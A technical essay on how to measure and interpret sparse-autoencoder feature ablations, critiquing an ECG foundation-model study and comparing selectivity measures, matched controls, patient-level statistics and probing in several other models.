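Removing a feature changes the logit by the product of the feature's average activation in the recording and the overlap between the readout's weights and the feature's direction. The overlap is the same for every patient, so the effect on a given readout can differ between patients only because the average activation differs. For example, suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on 60 of a recording's 1,200 tokens and is inactive on the rest, so its average activation is 0.25. If the overlap is 2.48, removing the feature lowers the logit by 0.62. In a recording of the same length where the feature has the same activation on 120 tokens, removing it lowers the logit by 1.24.

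An ablation measured on the mean therefore shows larger effects for abnormalities that recur in every beat. Left bundle branch block usually affects every beat, so its feature can be active on many tokens. If a feature for premature beats had the same overlap of 2.48 and the same peak activation of 5, but was active on only 12 tokens, removing it would lower the logit by just 0.12. Duan and colleagues compute AUROCs from the maximum activation, which would be 5 for both features. Removing the feature with the highest AUROC therefore may not have the largest effect.

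Duan and colleagues describe the rescaling in two ways. Their main description has a separate scale for each of the 768 coordinates, but their table of SAE settings lists centring and one overall scale. The formula covers both, because with one overall scale $D$ is a number times the identity matrix. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which description is right, since the two versions subtract vectors that point in different directions.

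They also do not say whether they added the reconstruction error back, but with linear readouts this makes no difference if they measured each change from the dose-1 reconstruction.

### Integrated gradients gives the same number

An attribution method estimates how much each input to a function contributes to its output. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, starts from a baseline such as all zeros and moves every input gradually to its real value. Along the way it tracks how sensitive the output is to each input. For a function $F$ of the activations $z$ with baseline $r$, the contribution of feature $j$ is

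$$A_j = (z_j - r_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial z_j}\big(r + \alpha\,(z - r)\big)\,d\alpha .$$

The integral matters when the sensitivity changes along the path. For the ECG readout it doesn't change. The score is a weighted sum of the average activations, and its sensitivity to $\bar z_j$ is always $w \cdot D d_j$. With a baseline of zero, the attribution is therefore

$$A_j = \bar z_j\,(w \cdot D d_j) = -\,\Delta s_j .$$

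A feature's attribution is exactly the drop in the logit that ablating it will produce. The feature with the largest attribution is therefore the one whose removal lowers the logit most, so the ablation experiment cannot fail on the recordings used to choose it. It could fail only on other recordings, if the feature were much weaker there.

Attribution and ablation are guaranteed to agree only when the readout is linear. Guo and colleagues removed single features in the middle of four language models and compared each effect with a prediction from the gradient on the same prompt. The prediction had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, depending on the model. The remaining cases show that the two methods can disagree when nonlinear layers follow the edit, so ablation is a real check on attribution in such models.

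Duan and colleagues do not state which baseline they used, and the choice affects which feature they would have selected. Suppose one feature has an average activation of 1 in every patient, and another averages 0.6 in patients with left bundle branch block and zero in everyone else. Both have an overlap of 1 with the readout. With a baseline of zero, the first feature ranks higher, even though it adds the same amount to every score and so does not help separate patients. If the baseline is instead each feature's average in patients without the block, the first feature contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.6. Ablation to zero has the same weakness, because removing the first feature would lower the logit by 1 in every patient, with or without the block.

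### What the controls can rule out

The atrial fibrillation feature was meant to show that removing an arbitrary clinically meaningful feature doesn't move the target's logit. But Duan and colleagues picked a feature orthogonal to the readout, so $w \cdot D d_k = 0$ and the change is zero whatever the feature represents and however active it is. This assumes they measured the angle after undoing the rescaling; otherwise a small effect could remain. An atrial fibrillation feature picked without regard to its angle would have been a real test, because removing it could have moved the logit.

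The random feature is a better control because nothing forces its effect to be zero. It rules out the possibility that removing any feature of similar strength lowers the score. Still, we would expect a flat line. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in magnitude, so most features overlap very little with any given readout. Decoder directions are not random, though, and a few will overlap strongly. The comparison is between one randomly drawn feature and the top-ranked feature among about 6,500 live ones.

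A readout with no clinical meaning would show the same pattern. Suppose someone shuffled the diagnoses among the patients, trained a readout on the shuffled labels, and chose the feature with the largest attribution on the highest-scoring recordings. Removing that feature would lower the logit linearly. Removing an orthogonal feature would have no effect, and removing a random one would probably have very little. The shape of the result therefore can't establish Duan and colleagues' claim that the features are units in which the model represents heart disorders. Adding a shuffled-label readout to the experiment would show how large a drop the selection procedure produces by itself.

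### How much of the score rests on one feature

The four numbers are still informative about this frozen encoder and this particular readout. The drop of 0.62 shows that one nameable feature supplies a noticeable part of the score for left bundle branch block. It could have been 0.02 if the readout had drawn on thousands of features in tiny amounts. If a hospital used exactly this readout on CSFM embeddings, the result would apply directly to its classifier. An auditor could learn, for instance, that much of a mortality score comes from a feature for pacemaker spikes.

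The drops are moderate, though. If a recording starts with a probability of 0.95 for left bundle branch block, subtracting 0.62 from the logit lowers the probability to 0.91, and a starting probability of 0.99 falls to 0.98. Most high-confidence diagnoses would remain after the removal, so the rest of the embedding also supports them. Duan and colleagues do not report the starting logits, so we can't calculate what fraction of each score the feature supplies.

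The missing starting values also make it risky to compare targets. Each target has its own readout, and the size of a readout's weights depends on how strongly its training penalised large weights. Doubling all the weights doubles every drop without changing how the readout ranks patients. A fairer measure would divide the drop by the average difference in logit between patients with and without the target. If that difference were 6 for left bundle branch block, the feature would account for about a tenth of it. If it were 1.5, the share would be about two fifths. (For this comparison one would also subtract the drop in patients without the target, to allow for features that everyone has.)

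The 80 ECGs are also an unusual group. Duan and colleagues do not define "high-confidence", but presumably the readout gave these recordings high scores. Such recordings tend to contain more of whatever raises the score, so the average drop among all positive cases is probably smaller than the published one.

Because the readout is linear, one can compute every feature's share without running any ablations. The score splits exactly into

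$$s = \text{constant} + \sum_i \bar z_i\,(w \cdot D d_i) + w \cdot D\bar e ,$$

where $\bar e$ is the average reconstruction error. Sorting the terms would show whether the leading feature stands far above the rest or just ahead of a hundred others. The last term would show how much of the score comes from the 3% of the variance that the SAE leaves out. That share could be well above 3% if the readout happens to draw on a direction that the SAE reconstructs badly.

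The experiment cannot show that CSFM itself uses the feature, because the edit comes after the last encoder layer, and Duan and colleagues discarded the decoder that followed it in pretraining. Even the classifiers that Gu and colleagues built on CSFM would be unaffected. They take a class token as input, an extra token that collects information from the signal tokens through attention in each layer. The class token has its final value by the end of layer 6, so changing the signal tokens after that cannot alter it.

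### Editing an earlier layer

A stronger experiment would remove a feature at an earlier layer and let the remaining layers run. Duan and colleagues have already trained an SAE for each of the six layers, so the features are available. For left bundle branch block, the best feature at layer 3 reaches an AUROC of 0.970, almost as high as the 0.979 at layer 6. An experimenter could remove that layer 3 feature from every token, then run layers 4 to 6 as usual. Atrial fibrillation would need a later edit, since its best feature reaches only 0.867 at layer 3 but 0.950 at layer 5.

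Part of the effect would still be arithmetic. Each layer adds its update to the residual stream, so whatever a feature contributes at layer 3 is still present at layer 6 unless a later layer cancels it. The readout can pick up this contribution directly, even if layers 4 to 6 don't use it. The formula above gives the size of this direct part, with the feature's direction and scale taken from the layer-3 SAE. Subtracting it from the total effect leaves the part that layers 4 to 6 produce because their input has changed. For example, if the logit falls by 0.5 and the direct part is 0.1, the other 0.4 comes from later computation that depended on the feature, and the published experiment has no evidence of such dependence.

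Using the class token as the output separates direct effects from those through later layers even more cleanly. Signal tokens affect the class token only through attention, so removing a feature from them at layer 3 has no direct effect, and any change in the prediction must have passed through later layers. This would also be the kind of readout that Gu and colleagues use for diagnosis and for predicting mortality.

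Researchers should choose a feature using one set of patients and measure its effect on another. Duan and colleagues keep SAE training and evaluation patients apart, but they do not say which ECGs they used to compute the attributions. If they used the same 80 ECGs as for the ablation, the drops are slightly too large, because the top feature among thousands ranks first partly by chance in that sample. *ECG-InterpBench* (Duan and Qiu, 2026), which compares six ECG encoders including CSFM, avoids this problem. For each of 49 ECG measurements, it selects the most strongly correlated feature on 4,096 training recordings and then tests that feature on 2,862 other patients. The benchmark measures correlations rather than the effects of ablation, but the same split would work for ablations.

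The benchmark's main dataset, the German collection PTB-XL, would also suit the ablation test. Gu and colleagues did not pretrain CSFM on it, so its patients are new to both the encoder and the SAE, and cardiologists supplied its diagnoses. Duan and colleagues have already run their SAEs on PTB-XL without retraining, and the features were about as active as on the Boston data. An experimenter could fix the readout and the feature on Boston patients, predict the drop from the gradient, and then measure it on PTB-XL. Ideally, the test would cover several readouts for each removal. It would also be repeated with a retrained SAE, because Duan and Qiu found that separate training runs on CSFM recover only partly matching features.

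## How a selective effect is measured

The effect size of an ablation is the change in its target, the output that the experimenter expects the feature to influence. Changes in other outputs are off-target effects, and the ablation is selective to the degree that it changes the target more than the rest. Suppose removing a feature lowers the logit for left bundle branch block by 0.6. If it also lowers the logits for ten unrelated disorders by 0.6, the feature matters to the model's outputs, but there is no evidence that it is specific to left bundle branch block.

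Experimenters should decide which outputs count as off-target before they run the ablation. In an ECG model, for example, removing a feature for bundle branch block should also lower the wide-QRS score, because the block widens the QRS complex. That drop is not a failure of selectivity. If experimenters choose the off-target outputs afterwards, they can explain away any unwelcome drop as expected.

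### 392 ablations that all made the forecast worse

Chronos is a forecasting model that sorts the values of a time series into 4,096 bins and predicts the next bins much as a language model predicts words. Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained SAEs on several of its layers and ran 392 single-feature ablations on data from electricity transformers. Each ablation made the forecast worse. Mishra concludes that the model actively uses each tested feature and can't recover its information from the other features.

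The measure of quality was the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares a predicted distribution with what happened. Lower is better, and when the forecast is a single value, the score equals the absolute error.

The edited run used decoded SAE activations with one feature set to zero, without adding the reconstruction error back, but the baseline was the unedited model. Each rise in CRPS therefore includes the effect of replacing the embedding with its reconstruction, whichever feature is removed. If the replacement alone raises CRPS, even removing a feature that never fires would appear to make the forecast worse.

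| Encoder block | Features removed singly | Median rise in CRPS | Largest rise | CRPS from start to end of joint removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
| 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
| 23 (last) | 64 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 3.62 to 2.73 |
| 23, longer run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 3.59 to 3.58 |

In the longer run at block 23, removing any one of 200 features raised CRPS by about 2.37, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. But the score stayed flat as more features were removed together, up to all 200, which would be unlikely if each feature separately accounted for a rise of 2.37. Both results would make sense if swapping in the reconstruction raised CRPS by roughly 2.37 and removing one feature or 200 then added almost nothing. The score of the full reconstruction, with no feature removed, would show whether this is right, but Mishra doesn't report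 it. Mishra suggests that the last block contains features that suit other kinds of data and slightly harm forecasts on this one. That could explain why removing features together sometimes improves the forecasts, but not why removing nearly any one feature worsens them by the same amount.

In block 11, by contrast, removing feature 4616 raised CRPS by 38.61, while the median rise was 1.26. Sampling noise aside, any rise common to all the ablations can't exceed the smallest one, so it must be below the median, and feature 4616 must matter a good deal by itself. Yet removing 64 features together, apparently including this one, gave a CRPS of only 25.32, which could happen if some of these features partly cancel each other.

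The experiment recorded only the overall forecast score, so it did not measure selectivity. Many block-11 features correlate with sudden jumps in artificial series, and Mishra infers that the model relies on detecting abrupt changes. A test of selectivity would remove one of those features and compare how much the error increases just after a jump with how much it increases on smooth stretches.

Ranking features by effect size can favour unspecific ones. In GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that removing one of the 50 most important features raised the prediction loss by 0.0966 on average. The largest effects came mainly from features that help rebuild the dominant direction in the embeddings. When Delisle and Tan excluded features aligned with that direction, removing one of the new top 50 raised the loss by only 0.0130 on average.

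### Differences and ratios

The two simplest measures of selectivity are the target effect minus the off-target effect, and the target effect divided by the off-target effect. They can rank the same features in opposite orders. Here are three invented features, with effects written as drops in logit:

| Feature | Target drop | Off-target drop | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 6 |
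| B | 0.02 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 20 |
| C | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.5 |

Feature B has by far the highest ratio, but removing it would lower a probability of 0.50 only to 0.495. Its ratio is high because its off-target drop is nearly zero. The ratio is also unstable. If noise raised the off-target drop from 0.001 to 0.004, the ratio would fall from 20 to 5. This problem could arise in practice, since researchers have used a similar specificity ratio on Geneformer, a model of gene activity in single cells.

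The difference has the opposite weakness. It gives A and C the same value, although removing A does little damage elsewhere and removing C does serious damage.

One remedy is to require a minimum target effect before computing any ratio, and another is to add a small constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.05, the ratios become 4.0 for A, 0.4 for B and 1.4 for C, which is a more sensible order. The experimenter should choose the constant in advance and make it about as large as the changes that noise alone produces. The two raw effects should be reported with any summary computed from them.

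When there are several off-target outputs, it is better to average the absolute changes in their scores, because in a signed average a rise in one score can cancel a fall in another. An average of absolute changes can still hide a large effect on one output. If a removal lowers one off-target score by 0.4 and leaves nine others unchanged, the average is 0.04. Also reporting the largest off-target change would reveal that effect.

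### Putting the changes on a common scale

Subtracting or dividing two effects makes sense only if they are in comparable units. If one ECG readout gives age in years and another gives QRS width in milliseconds, their raw effects are not comparable. Logits may also be on different scales, even though they look comparable.

Measuring each logit's drop in units of its standard deviation across unedited recordings can change which effect is larger. Suppose a removal lowers the target logit by 0.6 and an off-target logit by 0.2, and their standard deviations are 4 and 0.5. The raw drop is three times as large for the target. In standard deviations, the drops are 0.15 for the target and 0.40 for the off-target logit, so by this measure the removal affected the off-target logit more.

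A drop in a readout can be divided by the readout's standard deviation or by the average gap between its positive and negative cases. Dividing by the gap is fairer for the ECG drops. The results can differ because a readout that hardly separates its classes may still vary a lot between patients for other reasons, so the same drop can be small compared with the standard deviation and large compared with the gap.

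AUROC uses the same scale for every readout, but a readout that starts higher can lose more before it reaches 0.5, the score for guessing. One that starts at 0.95 can lose 0.45, while one that starts at 0.65 can lose only 0.15. If a removal brings both down to 0.5, the first loses three times as much AUROC, even though the removal destroyed all the useful information in both.

### One removal and many readouts

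A table showing the effect of every ablation on every readout keeps information that would be lost in a single number. The values in the table below are invented, and each drop is measured in standard deviations of that readout's logit.

| Removed feature | Left bundle branch block | Wide QRS | Atrial fibrillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bundle branch block | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
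| Unnamed | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.30 |

The other numbers in a row show what else a removal damages. Someone who measured only the first column could mistake the unnamed feature for a bundle branch block feature. Reading down a column shows whether a readout is fragile, meaning that it drops whichever feature is removed. If every removal lowered the first score by about 0.5, the result in the first row would be weak evidence of a selective effect, even if the other numbers in that row were small.

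The best evidence of a selective effect is a pair of removals in which removing one feature lowers one score and spares another, and removing a second feature does the reverse. This pattern can't be explained by one score being easier to disrupt than the other.

*Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) measures a selective effect in POYO+, a transformer trained on recordings of neurons in the visual cortex of 256 mice. The mice had watched striped patterns drifting in eight directions, and the model predicted the direction from the neural activity with about 45% accuracy, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 192 features sat just before the model's final linear layer. Zeroing a group of features tuned to 0° substantially reduced accuracy for 0° patterns and changed it little for the other seven directions.

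This is evidence of selectivity, but it is weaker than it looks because the model must choose one of the eight directions. If a removal lowers only the score for 0°, the model chooses 0° less often, and its accuracy on the other directions can stay the same or even improve. Eight separate yes-or-no readouts would not protect that accuracy in this way.

The way Freeman and colleagues chose features also made a selective effect more likely. They judged a feature's tuning from the probabilities the model assigned to each direction, not from the patterns the mice saw. They removed features that were active when the model favoured 0°, and found that it then did worse on 0°. They describe no comparison with equally active features chosen another way.

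Their second experiment concerned two kinds of inhibitory neuron, SST and VIP cells, named after molecules they produce. POYO+ was not trained to predict cell types, but a classifier could identify them from its embeddings. Removing the SST-linked features cut the accuracy for SST from 0.73 to 0.56 and had no significant effect on VIP. According to Freeman and colleagues, the accuracy for SST did not fall further because some features carry information about both cell types. The experiment lacked the reverse test, which would remove the VIP features and check that accuracy for SST holds.

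### The area between two performance curves

The EEG study by Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues measures selectivity over a whole series of edits. They used recordings of the brain's electrical activity from 3,036 people, about 30% of them abnormal, and three models called SleepFM, REVE and LaBraM. The concepts were abnormality, age group, sex, psychiatric medication and anti-seizure medication. For each concept and layer, they did the following:

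1. Train a linear probe for the target concept and another for an off-target concept on the SAE's reconstructions, then freeze both.
2. Rank the SAE features by how closely their decoder directions line up with the direction that separates recordings with and without the target concept.
3. Clamp a fraction $f$ of the features, starting from the top of the ranking. Clamping here means setting each activation to its average in a chosen group, such as the normal recordings.
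4. Decode the result, read both probes, and repeat for larger values of $f$.

Editing groups of features can't show what any single feature does, and the groups can be large. In one example, 164 of the 1,024 features in a SleepFM dictionary had to be clamped before the frequency content of an abnormal recording fully matched the normal range.

The measure is the area between the two probes' AUROC curves:

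$$\Delta = \int_0^1 \big(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{off-target}}(f) - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{target}}(f)\big)\,df .$$

Since $f$ runs from 0 to 1, this is just the off-target probe's average AUROC minus the target probe's. When $f = 1$, every edited recording has the same activations, and neither probe can tell the recordings apart. The area therefore depends on which concept disappears first. They then subtract the average area for random rankings $\pi$:

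$$\tilde\Delta = \Delta(\text{concept ranking}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[\Delta(\pi)] .$$

The excess selectivity, $\tilde\Delta$, is $\Delta$ with the concept ranking minus $\Delta$ with random rankings. Suppose the target probe starts at 0.95 and the off-target probe at 0.75. With the concept ranking, they average 0.60 and 0.70 over the sweep, so $\Delta = 0.70 - 0.60 = 0.10$. With random rankings, they average 0.90 and 0.72, so $\Delta = 0.72 - 0.90 = -0.18$. The excess selectivity is therefore $0.10 - (-0.18) = 0.28$.

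The subtraction is necessary because the raw area depends on where the curves start. If the probes started at 0.70 and 0.90, they would show a gap of 0.20 in favour of "selectivity" before any edit.

Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues sort their results into three regimes, using the target probe's AUROC before any edit and the excess selectivity:

| Regime | Initial AUROC | Excess selectivity | Examples |
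|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded and steerable | High | High | Abnormality and age in SleepFM layers 2 and 3; anti-seizure medication in LaBraM layer 12 |
| Encoded but not steerable | High | About zero | Abnormality in representative REVE layers |
| Weakly encoded | Below 0.7 | Little room for an effect | Sex in all three models |

Their "wrecking-ball" cases belong to the second regime. When they targeted psychiatric medication in SleepFM layer 1, the abnormality probe collapsed along with the medication probe. The same happened with age in LaBraM layer 4. Both would have looked like successes if only the target probe had been measured.

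The random rankings are a weak control because the randomly chosen features are not matched for activity. A uniformly random order can begin with features that seldom fire, and clamping those changes little. A concept ranking that damages everything can therefore look selective. If the concept ranking in the invented example destroyed everything at once, so that the probes averaged 0.55 and 0.54, the area would be −0.01. Compared with the random value of −0.18, the excess selectivity would be 0.17, even though both concepts collapsed together. Equally active random features would presumably have flattened both curves too, bringing the excess close to zero.

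This bias arises when the target probe starts higher than the off-target one, and it reverses when the target starts lower. Inspecting the curves themselves is a good safeguard. In the clearest published cases, the off-target AUROC holds up while the target's falls, which a general collapse could not produce. However, each test has only one off-target concept, which is age when the target is abnormality and abnormality for every other target. A removal could therefore ruin sleep staging, for example, but spare abnormality, and the measure would not change.

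### Matched controls

To measure off-target effects, researchers remove the same feature and measure a different output. As a control, they remove a different feature and measure the original output to find out how far the score would have fallen anyway. If the control is poorly chosen, the target feature's effect will easily exceed it. Many features in the ECG dictionary are dead, so removing an unmatched one could easily have no effect. This is a good reason to use a matched control, as Duan and colleagues did.

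Hoang and colleagues show how much a matched control adds. They gave Gemma-2-2B tasks in which it has to pick up a rule from the prompt. In one task, the prompt assigns an answer word to each set of trigger words, and the model must find the trigger words among distractors and give the right answer. They looked for features that were active at the last token in at least 90% of the examples, and found nine. Removing all nine at that token, with the reconstruction error added back, cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. (Accuracy started at 100% because they kept only examples that the model had answered correctly.)

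Removing each of 20 other sets of nine features, with similar activation frequency and average strength, left accuracy at 93.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points. Removing nine features this active therefore lowers accuracy by about 6 points on average, and the other 75 points of the drop from removing the original nine are specific to those features.

Controls matter more when the effect is small. In a test with a different SAE, the task was to copy a word from earlier in the prompt. Removing the chosen features lowered accuracy from 100% to 95.7%, and removing matched sets lowered it to 98.3%, so about two fifths of the 4.3-point drop was not specific to the chosen features.

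Features can beat a matched control on one task and still affect others. In the SAE with the nine features, five features met the same criterion for copying. Hoang and colleagues report an overlap of 0.40 between the two sets (shared features divided by all features in either set), which means four features are in both. Removing the five copying features reduced copying accuracy to 65.1%, so removing the nine would probably harm copying too. The nine features seem to serve several tasks that involve reusing words from the prompt.

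Matching controls for activity also leaves out the feature's direction, which matters just as much when the readout is linear. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to match direction too. In six language models, they removed features that fire on a single word, one at a time, and measured that word's logit. Controls of similar strength had almost no effect on that logit.

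The harder control used features whose decoder directions were as close as possible to the word's input embedding. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, removing a single-word feature lowered the word's logit by 1.908 on average, and removing one of these controls lowered it by 1.318. A roughly similar direction was therefore enough to reproduce about 70% of the effect. Closer controls might have reproduced more, since the typical gap in cosine across the Llama layers was 0.51. Removing single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than removing controls in eight of the nine layers tested. In the ninth, layer 6 of Gemma-2-2B, both lowered it by 0.005.

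In two of seven combinations of model and SAE, the easier controls had a median effect of zero to five decimal places, possibly because most of them were inactive at the positions measured. Cho and colleagues matched features by how strongly they fire when active, which doesn't ensure that the controls are active at those positions. Matching should therefore cover activity at the edited tokens, not just over the whole dataset.

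### Patients, not recordings

Many recordings from a few patients contain less information than the same number from different patients. If $n$ recordings come in equal groups of $m$ per patient, and the effects within a patient have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number is about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho} .$$

If 80 ECGs come from 20 patients, four from each, and results from the same patient have a correlation of 0.8, they provide about as much information as 24 independent ECGs. Treating all 80 as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of 1.8.

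The difference is larger in the EEG study, which cuts recordings averaging 34 minutes into one-minute windows. Its test set contains about 300 people, a tenth of the subjects, but roughly 10,000 windows. Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues kept all of each person's windows in either the training data or the test data, so the probes weren't tested on people they were trained on. An error bar computed from windows would still be far too narrow.

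A patient-level bootstrap gives a confidence interval that accounts for patients having several recordings. The experimenter draws patients at random with replacement, takes all the recordings of each patient drawn, recomputes the selectivity measure, and repeats the process perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. Duan and colleagues resample patients this way for their AUROCs. They also put bootstrap bands on their ablation curves, but don't say whether they resampled patients or ECGs.

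A test for a selective effect should resample the measure of selectivity itself. Freeman and colleagues found a significant drop for SST cells but not for VIP cells, which doesn't establish that the two drops differ. If the drops were 0.17 and 0.10 with a standard error of 0.07 each, only the first would be significant, and the difference of 0.07 could easily be due to chance. A direct test would compute the SST drop minus the VIP drop in each resample. Their error bars also come from only three cross-validation folds, split by recording session. Mice typically had three sessions each, so the same animal could appear in both training and test data.

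### Testing many features

Testing each of 8,192 features at the usual 5% level would flag about 410 of them even if none had any effect. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is the common correction. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05\,\frac{k}{m} .$$

The first $k$ results then count as significant. This is meant to keep false positives to about 5% of them, on average.

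Cho and colleagues applied the correction to 208 tests, each comparing single-word features with controls in one layer of one model. In 178 tests, removing the single-word features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the controls. The cut-off at rank 178 is $0.05 \times 178/208 = 0.043$, so one layer with a p-value of 0.047 failed, although it would have passed as a single test. The correction doesn't measure the size of an effect. All 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B passed, although the average drop in one of them was only 0.006 logits.

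A correction for one test is too lenient when the experimenter has picked the feature from thousands for its large effect, as in the ECG study. If 6,500 features had no real effect and their measured drops were pure noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the largest drop would still average about 0.19. The experimenter can again use shuffled labels to set a fair threshold, by repeating the whole search on them many times, keeping the largest drop from each search, and checking whether the largest drop with the real labels exceeds nearly all of them.

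## How ablation differs from probing

In a hypothetical ECG model, two features have equal activations in every recording. One fires on the wide QRS complex of left bundle branch block, and the other on the distorted T wave that follows as the ventricles recover. The score for the block comes from a linear readout whose weights overlap with the QRS feature's direction but are at right angles to the T-wave feature's.

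The QRS and T-wave features have the same activations, so they have the same AUROC for the diagnosis, and probes trained on them do equally well. But removing the QRS feature lowers the logit, while removing the T-wave feature doesn't change it. Collecting more recordings would not reveal this difference, because the two features always activate together in them. Ablation reveals it by creating a case missing from the data, in which one feature is present and the other is absent.

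### What a good probe score leaves open

A high AUROC, for a probe or a single feature, shows that the embedding contains enough information to recover the concept, but not whether a later layer or a readout uses that information.

A probe may detect something that only correlates with the concept. Barez and colleagues give the example of a part-of-speech probe that works by detecting word frequency. They also warn that a sufficiently flexible probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise.

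Even when a probe recovers the right concept, the model may make little use of it. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear methods could recover the relation between a concept and its parent category in all four language models tested. Changing the embedding along the directions these methods found had very different effects across the models. In Qwen3 14B, accuracy was often reasonable, but changing the embedding gave only weak control over the words the model predicted.

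### Amnesic probing

Before researchers had SAEs for language models, they were already testing whether a model uses the information a probe can decode. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues studied BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They trained a linear classifier to detect a grammatical property, removed the directions it used from the embedding, and repeated this until no new classifier did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT predicted words after this concept erasure.

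Linear probes found the starts and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, compared with about 59% for guessing. Removing this information did not reduce word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2% and 94.3%. Removing detailed part-of-speech information cut it from 94.1% to 12.3%. Across six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with how much removal reduced word-prediction accuracy, although six is too few to say much about the relationship in general.

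In these tests, BERT's input included the word it was predicting, which is why its accuracy was so high. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points. A property that seems unused in one setting may therefore matter a little in another.

The removal method also deleted too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment and needed 765 projections to remove detailed parts of speech. Word prediction accuracy fell to 14.6%, but removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 4.9%, so the large drop was no evidence that BERT used parts of speech. A method that removes only one direction for each of the 45 categories lowered accuracy to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it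 at 93.9%. This was again evidence that BERT used the property, but the drop was 29 points instead of 80.

### Why observation does not fix the effect of an edit

In October 2026, Guo and colleagues proved that records of a model's activations and outputs generally don't determine what an intervention will do. Suppose, for example, that two prompts have embeddings $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, with outputs 0 and 1. The rules "output $= x_1$" and "output $= x_1 + 5x_2$" both fit these observations, because $x_2$ is zero in both prompts. Any other number in place of the 5 would fit equally well. But if an experimenter adds 1 to the second coordinate, the output stays the same under the first rule and rises by 5 under the second.

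Every such rule gives the same correlations, significance tests and probe weights for these two observations, so none of these statistics can show which rule is true. More data would help only if the new embeddings varied along the direction of the edit, which they never would in the ECG thought experiment.

This problem occurs in small samples. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that had the same task, answer and length, and no group they evaluated had more than eleven prompts. The differences among eleven embeddings span at most ten dimensions, while each token's embedding has between 768 and 4,096 dimensions. More than 99% of the length of a typical ablation edit lay outside the span of those differences.

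In the proof, the output can be almost any smooth function of the embedding. Stronger assumptions about that function, or a large sample of embeddings that vary in every direction, could determine the effect. The experimenter also has the network itself, so they don't need to infer its behaviour from a sample. The network's gradient gives the slope of the output in every direction, including those in which the data never vary.

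### Three gaps between a probe and a gradient

Even with plenty of data, a linear probe can predict the wrong effect. To get a prediction from a probe, Guo and colleagues fit a straight line that relates the output to the feature's strength, then multiply its slope by the average change that the edit makes in that strength. This is the probe-implied change, $\rho$. They compare it with the first-order effect, $\alpha$, which multiplies the edit by the gradient on each input and averages the results. The difference splits exactly into three terms:

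$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e .$$

The Stein residual $s$ arises when the output is a curved function of the activation. Suppose a feature's strength is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the output is its cube. The outputs are then −1 and 1, so the fitted line has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. For an edit that adds 1, the probe predicts a rise of 1 and the gradient predicts a rise of 3, so $s = 1 - 3 = -2$.

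The omitted-variable term, $c$, applies to the two ECG features. Suppose two activations are always equal and the output is the second one. A probe trained on the first has a slope of 1, so it predicts that adding 1 to the first will raise the output by 1. The output doesn't change, so $c = 1$, because the slope came entirely from the second activation, which always accompanies the first.

The term $e$ is the covariance between the edit and the gradient. It matters for ablation because ablation removes more from some inputs than from others. Suppose a feature's activation $x$ is 0 on half the inputs and 2 on the rest, and the output is $x^2/4$. Ablation removes 1 on average, and the fitted line has a slope of 0.5, so the probe predicts an average change of −0.5. The gradient is 0 where $x = 0$ and 1 where $x = 2$, so the first-order effect is 0 on half the inputs and −2 on the rest, or −1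 on average. The difference, $e = -0.5$, arises because ablation only changes inputs where the output is more sensitive to the feature.

The table adds the effect that the full edit would actually have.

| Source of the gap | Probe-implied change | First-order effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved output | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit and gradient vary together | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

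In the last row, the probe is right and the gradient is wrong by a factor of two. The decomposition explains why a probe disagrees with a gradient. A gradient is exact only for very small edits, so experiments are needed to test whether it also predicts full ablations well.

The linear readouts in the ECG study have no curvature and the same gradient for every recording, so the terms $s$ and $e$ are both zero. A probe's prediction can then differ from the result of an ablation only because of an omitted variable.

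### Predicting the effect of a single removal

Guo and colleagues removed single features from GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B, and measured the change in the log-probability of the right answer. The tasks included naming capitals, adding numbers and completing sentences such as "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Gradient predictions of the change had the right sign in 91–97% of cases, but the changes implied by probes had the right sign in only 17–35%.

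| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The errors are in standard deviations of the log-probability within each task.

The probe's scores look low compared with random guessing, which would get the sign right half the time. This is because the probe often predicted exactly zero, which counts as wrong. It used only the final token, where many features never fire.

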